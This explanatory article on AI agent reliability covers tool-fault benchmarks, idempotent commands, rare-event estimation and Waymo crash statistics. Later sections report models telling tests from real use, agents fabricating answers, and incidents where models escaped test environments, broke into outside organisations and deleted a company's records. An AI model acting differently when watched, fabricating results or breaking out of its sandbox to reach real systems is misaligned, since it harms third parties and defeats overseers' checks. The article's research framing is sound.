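Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents answered 165 research questions from a benchmark called GAIA and handled 26 airline customer-service tasks from another, τ-bench. Each tool call had a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault. The researchers measured fault robustness as

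*R* = min(accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, 1).

Most models scored close to 1. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. The researchers had a language model rewrite each task as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations and small mistakes. Some models lost little accuracy, but others lost a good deal, especially on GAIA, where misreading a question can lead an agent to search for the wrong thing.

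Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, which sits between an agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. To choose realistic faults to inject, they collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 software projects and had a language model classify them. Of the 13,824 failures they could use, 91.3% were permanent.

They then carried out 1,350 runs with two open-weight models, three agent frameworks and 25 tasks. They switched on faults in 450 of those runs and used the rest as controls. With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model, with about 120 billion parameters, did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model.

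The finding on size is uncertain. The estimated difference in the share retained was close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, which is consistent with a substantial advantage for either model. The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but about half of that gap was present without faults.

### Why the results differ

It is unclear how often agents saw faults in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, because the printed code differs from the text. In the code, 20% of tool calls fail at first, and the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees a fault. Only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls would then reach the agent as faults. The text describes the agent itself as retrying, in which case it would see the full 20%. An agent that makes ten calls has a 19%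 chance of meeting at least one fault at the 2.1% rate and an 89% chance at the 20% rate.

In MCP-Injector, a permanent fault affected every later call, whichever tool the agent tried. It usually began with the first call, so most of these agents had no working tools for the entire task. A real server can stay down all day in the same way, but the profile probably exaggerates how often this happens. People tend to report bugs they can reproduce, so short-lived faults are rarer in bug reports than in real use. Iannillo and colleagues accept this and call their profile a stress test.

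In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) show how much the type of fault matters when the agents and scoring stay the same. They gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and a web service, with faults present in 2,100 runs. Every task had a second route to the answer. They graded each result as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact) or an honest failure. The table shows four of the nine faults they tested.

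| Fault | Does retrying help? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Not found | never | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Permission denied | never | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Incomplete data | never | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

Agents did about as well with a permanent "not found" fault as with a temporary timeout, so permanence alone can't explain the low scores in MCP-Injector. Whether the agent can find and use a way around the fault seems to matter more. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted a block that had stopped agents from changing file permissions, DeepSeek-V4 went from 9.7% correct to 81.9% on the "permission denied" fault, but the smallest model only went from zero to 4.2%.

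A research question can often be answered from several sources on the open web, whereas each MCP-Injector task relied on a single server. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about games but by only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do from memory.

Differences in scoring also widened the gap. Rabanser and colleagues counted successes and compared them with each model's own baseline. Iannillo and colleagues used a language model as a judge, which gave zero to an agent that correctly reported that its map tool was unavailable and offered to try something else. Another agent did its unit conversions without calling any tool and scored 9.3 for completing the task. If a scheduler lost its weather feed, an operator would probably want it to behave like the first agent.

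The models may also account for some of the difference. Rabanser and colleagues tested commercial models, several of them far more capable than the two open ones, whose memory was also limited to a fairly short 16,000 tokens (pieces of text). No model appears in both studies, so the effect of the models can't be separated from that of the other differences between them. Running the same models and tasks under both sets of faults would show how much the faults themselves matter.

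For now, the two results are compatible. Current agents can usually get past brief faults that come with an error message, but they do badly when every tool stays broken. Neither result is much evidence of how the scheduler would handle a single feed that keeps responding but returns yesterday's weather.

### When the reply to a command is lost

Faults can also change a system's effects on the outside world. Suppose the scheduler sends a generator a command to raise its output by 50 MW and receives no reply. Output may rise by 100 MW if the scheduler repeats the command, but it may not have changed if the scheduler treats the first command as successful.

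One remedy is to make commands *idempotent*, so that repeating them has no further effect. An example is using "set output to 350 MW" instead of "raise output by 50 MW". In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (November 2026), Xu tested whether this is enough. Xu stored 96 language-model responses from 24 invented cases and replayed the actions they proposed, such as updating a support ticket. Xu then crashed the software at chosen moments, lost its replies or damaged its records. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

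The full version of the software kept a ledger of actions, gave each one an identity so that the receiving system could reject duplicates, and checked with that system after a crash. Xu compared it with simpler versions and with versions that lacked particular parts. The counts were the same on Windows and Linux:

- *Repeated actions*: in 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each simpler version carried out the action more than once in 117. The full version never did.
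- *Without the ledger*: the software recovered in 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full version.
- *Without the check after a crash*: it repeated no actions, but in all 100 trials where it crashed just after acting, it could not tell whether the action had happened.

Preventing duplicates and finding out what happened are therefore separate tasks. The command "set output to 350 MW" is safe to repeat, but only a reading from the generator's meter shows whether it worked.

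The protection slowed the system. On Linux, the full version handled 42 actions a second, compared with 319 for the simplest. The full version also would not mark an action as finished without a stored record of it, so when Xu made record-keeping fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

The trials all reuse the same 24 cases, so the evidence is narrower than the large number of trials makes it look. Xu also wrote the system that received the actions. The figure of 117 depends on the mix of actions. In a follow-up with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions duplicated every new alert and ticket update, but they never duplicated a change to a case's status because the receiving system rejected the second attempt. No model ran during the trials, so the study can't show how an agent would react to an uncertain outcome.

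### Measuring graceful degradation

A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually and safely as conditions worsen. Testing at one fault level is not enough to show this. For example, two schedulers might face the same hot day with weather forecasts of different ages.

| Age of forecast | Scheduler 1, unserved energy | Scheduler 2, unserved energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 MWh | 0 MWh |
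| 6 hours | 10 MWh | 0 MWh |
| 12 hours | 20 MWh | 0 MWh |
| 24 hours | 40 MWh | 400 MWh |

A test at 12 hours would favour Scheduler 2, but only Scheduler 1 degrades gracefully. As with altered inputs, testers should increase the fault in steps and report performance at each step.

Gupta extends the curve to several kinds of stress. The *reliability surface* *R*(*k*, ε, λ) is the probability that an agent succeeds *k* times in a row, where ε measures how much the tester rewords the task and λ measures how often tools fail. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, had a 96.9% chance of succeeding twice in a row with neither stress and an 84.0% chance with both at their highest settings.

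A simple agent lost 7.5 percentage points when the fault level λ rose from 0 to 0.2, and one that reflected on its mistakes lost 10. Gupta measured only those two levels, so we can't tell whether the decline is steady or sudden. Gupta also concludes that limits on the number of requests do more harm than any other type of fault, but the evidence is weak, since 75 of 80 runs succeeded under those limits and 79 of 80 succeeded with timeouts.

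An average over faults can hide a serious weakness. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives two formulas for *N* tasks under *M* disturbances, where *s*ᵢₘ is 1 if the agent completes task *i* under disturbance *m* and 0 if it doesn't:

- Average success: (1/*NM*) Σᵢ Σₘ *s*ᵢₘ
- Worst-case success: (1/*N*) Σᵢ minₘ *s*ᵢₘ

An agent that handles four kinds of fault perfectly but always fails with the fifth has an average success rate of 80% across the five kinds and a worst-case rate of zero.

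Comparisons with normal performance also need care, because agents vary from run to run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks, with a single fault in most runs, and checked whether each run left files, bookings and other records in the same state as a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so the 59.6% match rate after a timeout was close to normal. Of the four faults tested, only removing a tool had a clear effect, lowering the match rate to 39.9%.

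Kraishan's measure covers an agent's actions but not what it tells the user. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user, every record stays intact, so the measure misses the error. The three grades that Kaynar and colleagues used catch this error. They also give credit for an honest report of failure, which an operator can act on.

### Wrong answers that look right

Kaynar and colleagues describe an agent that had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned only half the rows, with no error message, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Incomplete data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. The fault left the data unchanged in over a quarter of the runs where it occurred, so the rate when data were actually missing may well be higher.

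The researchers also varied only the content of the faulty reply. Agents fabricated an answer 35.2% of the time after an incomplete but believable reply, and 16.0% of the time after a notice that the data were unavailable.

Kraishan found a similar gap in what agents notice. When a tool's reply contained an error message, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs, but when it contained a plausible wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked properly, so some of that 58.8% may be false alarms.

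Retrying does little for stale data because a repeated request returns the same old article, so *Claw-Eval* (2026) tests stale data separately from random connection faults. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists tools that report success but return an out-of-date copy among the failures it does not yet cover. Coding agents also have trouble with stale data. In *SWE-Shift* (2026), all 17 systems scored 0% on tasks where evidence went out of date while they worked, although the test may also be unusually strict, given that every system failed it.

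It is less clear whether reasoning helps. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before acting. Yet Kraishan found that models built for reasoning noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than similar models that were not. This may be partly because Kraishan judged agents by what they said after the fault, so a model that spotted a problem in its private reasoning but did not mention it counted as having missed it.

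Telling agents to be careful did not solve the problem. Kraishan asked two models to check every result, but they detected wrong values no more often. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to make up data, which reduced fabrication overall but not when data were incomplete, because the agents did not detect that anything was missing.

Automatic checks have a similar weakness. Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model to supervise the agent, along with code that compared the numbers in its answer with what the tools had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when data was incomplete. The $32,000 total would pass such a check because it matches the rows the agent received.

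A useful check therefore needs information from outside the faulty reply. This could be a separate count of the rows for a database, or a thermometer reading from a power station for the scheduler. If the forecast for 5 a.m. differs from the measured temperature by six degrees, the scheduler should alert staff, even if the forecast is dated today.

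## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

After fixing the faults that testing reveals, an operator still has to decide whether the remaining failures are rare enough to accept. A search for failures can't show how often they will occur, because it selects disturbances for the damage they do. The operator can estimate the rate by counting failures in ordinary runs, but when failures are rare there may be none to count.

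### What a clean record rules out

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the *rule of three*.

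The commercial truck planner had no collisions in 2,000 randomly simulated cut-ins, which rules out only crash rates above 0.15%. A planner that crashed in one of every 1,000 such cut-ins would still have a 14% chance of completing all 2,000 without a crash.

The rule also requires independent runs. Suppose a scheduler runs for 2,000 summer hours without unserved demand, and only heatwaves pose a real danger. If those hours included four heatwaves, the operator has four trials, and the exact formula rules out only failure rates above 53% per heatwave.

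### How many miles without a death?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

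*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to show that automated vehicles have a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. It also criticises such estimates for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the crash reductions it has published.

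| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Chance can't explain a gap between 183 and 1,024. The human figure is adjusted upward for injury crashes not reported to the police, and without that adjustment the reduction would be roughly 74%. But the airbag comparison has no such adjustment and still shows 82%. In a separate study of about 50 million driverless miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). It found 76% fewer crashes of all kinds in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

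At the national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's target. Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none of its three most serious crashes was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. These bounds are only roughly comparable with the national rate, which counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways and country roads.

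One crash can therefore change the estimate. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after another car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparison ignores fault, so a crash like this could count against Waymo. This one happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas the figures cover, so it is not included.

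Waymo also simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the simulations contain only crashes that people caused, so they can't include a mistake that only a machine would make.

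Carmakers would like a cheaper substitute for road testing. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed the proposed ways to reduce the driving required and found that all of them had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road testing.

### Importance sampling

A simulator offers a freedom that roads don't, because the tester can choose the disturbances. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous disturbances common and then corrects for having done so. Let P(*x*) be the probability of disturbance *x* in reality and Q(*x*) its probability in the test. Let *fail*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. The true failure rate is

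*p* = Σ P(*x*) · *fail*(*x*) = Σ Q(*x*) · [P(*x*)/Q(*x*)] · *fail*(*x*).

Multiplying and dividing by Q changes nothing, but the right-hand side is now an average over draws from Q. The tester can therefore run *n* simulations drawn from Q and calculate

estimate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *fail*(*x*ᵢ) · P(*x*ᵢ)/Q(*x*ᵢ).

If a test makes a disturbance 1,000 times as common as it really is, each failure the disturbance causes counts as one thousandth of a failure.

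Suppose a system fails when standard normal noise exceeds 4, which has a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000. A thousand ordinary runs would have a 97% chance of containing no failures. The tester instead draws the noise from a normal distribution centred on 4 and weights each failure by P(*x*)/Q(*x*), which is e^(8 − 4*x*). A failure at *x* = 4 counts as 0.000335, and one at *x* = 5 as 0.000006. About half of the 1,000 runs fail, their weights add up to about 0.032, and dividing by 1,000 gives 3.2 in 100,000. The typical error is about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 7 million runs to be as accurate.

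### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Suppose the system also fails when the noise is below −3, and nobody knows this. The true failure rate is then about 138 in 100,000. Only about one in a trillion draws centred on 4 falls below −3, so the tester still gets an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, again with an apparent error of 7%. The estimate is 44 times too low, and the tester can't tell this from the data. The method is still unbiased in theory, because a draw below −3 would receive an enormous weight, but in practice no tester will see one.

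A partial remedy is to draw some of the runs from the real distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture. If a fraction α of runs comes from the special sampler and the rest from P, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With 1,000 runs split evenly, the tester has a 49% chance of seeing at least one failure below −3. Each such failure would have a weight of almost 2, so a single one would raise the estimate from about 3 in 100,000 to about 200 in 100,000. That is too high, but the tester can see from the jump that something is wrong. With 10,000 runs, such a failure is almost certain to appear.

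Dietrich and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with confidence 1 − β:

estimate + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*n*) + 7*W* ln(2/β)/(3(*n* − 1))

Here *V* is the variance of the weighted results and *W* is the largest possible weight. In their test on a car's adaptive cruise control, the gap between this bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, compared with 1/√*n* for plain sampling. For small tests, though, the bound is loose. With *W* = 2, 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 1.7%, while 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure give a bound of 0.3%. A regulator who needs a guarantee may therefore need many more runs than an engineer who needs a good estimate.

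### Splitting one in a million into six steps

Importance sampling requires a good guess about where failures lie. *Subset simulation* instead works towards them in stages, estimating the probability of reaching each stage from the one before and multiplying the results. A one-in-a-million failure can be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, which is easy to measure.

1. Run 1,000 ordinary simulations and score each by how close it came to failure.
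2. Keep the closest 100. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the survivors until there are 1,000 cases again. Accept changes at rates that preserve the real probabilities, and reject any that fall back below the threshold.
4. Set a new threshold at the top 10% and repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure.

With standard normal noise, the thresholds would be about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, and noise exceeds the last one time in a million. The procedure takes 5,500 simulations. If the cases at each stage were independent, the typical error would be 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that. The real error is larger because the new cases resemble the survivors they came from.

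The method can also miss failures. A search that starts from the largest values of the noise will move towards 4.75 and miss any failure below −3. The method also needs a score that measures how close the system is to failure. Spare megawatts work well for a scheduler, but an agent that deletes the wrong file may show no sign of trouble beforehand.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied a close relative of subset simulation to small language models. It estimated how often a random input would make a chosen word the model's top prediction, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no such input and returned zero. The paper's method avoids many of those zeros because it works on the network's internal values, which change smoothly. When over- and underestimates were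 penalised equally, the method beat the best alternative on two of three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the alternative could win because it tended to overestimate, which may be the preferable error in a safety case.

### Modelling where the failures lie

*Bayesian* methods start with a probability for each possibility and revise it as evidence arrives. In safety testing, the possibilities can be maps of where the system fails. Suppose a vehicle cuts in front of a truck that is closing on it at 10 metres per second. The truck crashes when the starting gap is 5 metres and stops safely when it is 10. Three more tests, at 7.5 metres (safe), 6.25 (crash) and 6.9 (crash), bring the total to five and put the boundary between 6.9 and 7.5 metres. If traffic records show that 0.2% of such cut-ins leave a gap smaller than the boundary, the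 crash rate for these cut-ins is about 0.2%.

With several parameters, the boundary is a surface, and testers often model it with a *Gaussian process*. This assumes that similar settings lead to similar outcomes, and it gives both a prediction and a margin of error for every setting. Dietrich and colleagues let the model choose most of the tests. With passes scored as 0 and failures as 1, they run the setting with the lowest value of

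|*m* − 0.5| − κσ,

where *m* is the prediction, σ is its uncertainty and κ sets how much uncertainty matters. This favours settings near the predicted boundary and settings about which little is known. They choose the remaining tests at random, in case the model has settled on the wrong region.

Estimating the failure rate directly from the map is risky if the map is wrong. Some autopilots passed hard merging tests and then failed easier ones, which contradicts the assumption that similar settings lead to similar outcomes. A smooth model could easily miss such a pocket of failures. Dietrich and colleagues instead use importance sampling, drawing some runs from the predicted region and mixing them with ordinary runs. Errors in the map then make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, although a test with few runs can still miss the pocket.

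The same logic can combine road miles with earlier evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, a co-author of a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's work argues that this is more realistic than treating mileage as the only evidence, since nobody launches a car without extensive precautions. Suppose engineers see a 90% chance that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human average and a 10% chance that it is double the average. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance of the bad case falls to 1.4%. If they had initially put that chance at 50%, it would still be 11% after the same mileage. A sceptic will therefore want to know what evidence supports the initial estimate.

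### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a harmful answer that never appears in 1,000 tests may appear daily among millions of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such behaviour from small samples in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each test prompt, even when it is tiny. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

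Under Jones and colleagues' rule, −log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample, and small errors in those probabilities can greatly change the forecast. If the figure for 1,000 prompts had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.03%, about 50 times lower.

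They tested the method on models from 2024, using prompts for instructions on making dangerous substances. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. When they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. The largest simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the sample, so forecasts for billions of prompts depend on the line staying straight beyond the range they tested.

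Measuring each prompt's probability by repeated sampling takes many samples, and later researchers have used importance sampling to reduce the number. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a model less safe by adjusting its internal activity, sample harmful answers from the altered version, and weight them by how likely the original was to produce them. They matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Such estimates are needed because a model that rarely gives harmful answers on a single attempt may still give them over many attempts. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but 74.0% at least once when asked each 10,000 times.

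Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of even rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events that rare fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability on average, or a factor of about 16.

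That accuracy is useful for telling a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion one, though the larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters. The main danger is again missing a kind of failure. Training can concentrate on a few easily found ways of producing the event, so Yang and colleagues monitor the weights and restrain the copy when a few samples begin to dominate. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead explore by making small changes to existing outputs. When Yang's team tried this approach on their own events, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

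### After a shift

All of these methods assume that the tester knows how likely each disturbance is and that those probabilities will stay the same. Rare-event estimates are unusually sensitive to that assumption. If the standard deviation of the noise in the earlier example rises by 25%, the noise becomes about 22 times as likely to exceed 4 (69 in 100,000, up from 3.2), though ordinary performance might hardly change.

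If the tester knows the new distribution and the old runs covered the disturbances that now matter, recalculating the weights is enough to update the estimated failure rate, as it is with old records under covariate shift.

When the new distribution is unknown, the tester can still bound the failure rate. If no disturbance becomes more than ten times as likely, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold. Worst-case distributions give similar limits for other kinds of shift. For language models, a tenfold limit would be optimistic. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of users ask the same thing in their own words.

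### After a software update

An update changes the system's response to each disturbance, so recalculating the weights is not enough. Strictly, the mileage count used in the rule of three restarts at zero after each update. If 270 million miles were spread evenly over ten software versions, the latest would have 27 million. Even with no deaths, those miles would rule out only death rates above 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human average.

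Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It says that dividing them by release would weaken the statistics, and that it assesses each new release separately before using it. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far. Using the pooled figures to forecast the next release's safety assumes that the release is no worse than its predecessors, and that assumption depends on the separate assessments. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) found that practitioners at a carmaker still regard the reuse of safety evidence across updates as an open question.

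An engineer can reuse some of the earlier work by running the new version on the disturbances that made the old one fail. Weighting these runs as before shows whether the known failures have become rarer. But the sampler was built around the old version's weaknesses, so it may almost never sample the disturbances that cause a new kind of failure. The engineer should therefore do a new search and a fresh batch of ordinary runs before making any new estimate.

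### Against an adversary

A failure rate is an average over a distribution of disturbances, so it doesn't apply to an adversary who can choose the disturbance. In the noise example, the failure rate is 3.2 in 100,000, but someone who can set the noise to 4.1 can make the system fail every time. KataGo's results against ordinary amateurs would have suggested that it almost never loses to weak players, yet an adversary that amateurs could beat won 97.3% of its games against KataGo.

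Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to adversaries who don't adapt, and they leave shifts between test and deployment to later work. Within those limits, an estimate can help an operator decide how many attempts to allow. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request. A user limited to 1,000 attempts would have a 0.1% chance of getting one. But the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the probability to 19%, so someone who found it would need about five attempts.

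## What a passed stress test can and cannot show

An operator whose scheduler has passed every stress test still has to decide whether to put it in charge of the grid. Four premises link "it passed these tests" to "it is safe enough to deploy":

1. The tests resemble the conditions of deployment.
2. The system behaves the same way in tests as in real use.
3. Nobody used the tests as a training target.
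4. The system has not changed since the tests.

Any of these can be false even when every test result is accurate.

### Do simulated results carry over?

Most of the tests described so far ran in simulators. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead: *false confidence*, when it misses failures that happen in reality, and *false alarms*, when it produces failures that don't.

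Both occurred in an experiment reported in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025). The researchers tested two driving systems in a small vehicle on an indoor track and ran the same tests in a simulated copy. One system steered directly from camera images, while the other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them. In a third kind of test, called *mixed reality*, the real vehicle drove while the researchers inserted virtual objects into its sensor readings. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road.

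| System and course | Simulation | Mixed reality | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator overestimated the camera system's risk of failure on one course and underestimated it on the other, so no single correction factor could fix its results. The depth-sensor system failed because it misjudged where the obstacles were. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' true positions, it passed all eight runs on the real track.

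These are small samples from a toy-sized vehicle. Even if the simulated and real vehicles were equally likely to fail, a split as uneven as four failures in eight runs against none in eight would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The results show that a simulator can be wrong in both directions, but a truck company can't use them to estimate how often its own simulator is wrong.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) provides some evidence from eight track runs of a full-sized car, using two tests that the car had failed in simulation. Five runs were unsafe, including one collision. In another test, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the hazard, but the real one came within 1.94 m on its first run. The simulator was useful for finding dangerous situations but much less reliable for estimating the safety margin.

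Making a simulator look more realistic may not solve the problem. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, only 61 measured more than one kind of quantity, such as sensor readings and driving behaviour, and even those don't establish which differences from reality change a test's result.

An operator can instead measure how often the simulated and real verdicts agree. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) calls for formal reasoning about this agreement. In a simple version of that reasoning, let *q* be the probability that a system fails in reality in a case that it passes in simulation. If the scheduler passes every simulated case, its real failure rate is *q*. Suppose the operator compares 300 live days with simulations of the same days and finds no real failure on a day that passed in simulation. By the rule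 of three, *q* could still be as high as 1%, and a million more simulated passes would not lower that limit.

The same difficulty arises when developers test customer-service agents with a second language model playing the customer, as they often do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing only the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. If an agent does well with simulated customers, a company should therefore test it with some real ones before relying on its score.

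### Does the system behave the same when tested?

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position. During a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary drives, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

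Language models can often tell tests from real use too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

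Asking a model whether it is being tested shows only whether it can recognise a test. Unless asked, the model may never consider the question, or it may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Some models do raise the possibility unprompted. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

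Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch deliberately, whereas a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. That makes the problem harder to rule out by questioning the developers or reading the code. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use worked for cars and still applies here. For the scheduler, the operator could replay recorded live days through the test equipment. If the schedules differ from the ones it produced live, something about the test is changing its behaviour.

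### Tests that reached the real internet

A system may also behave worse when it treats its surroundings as a test, and in 2026 this caused real damage. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

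In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic described the incidents in an assessment published in September:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
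- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the company's user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside systems while looking for its target, and stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it broke into an outsider's machine instead.

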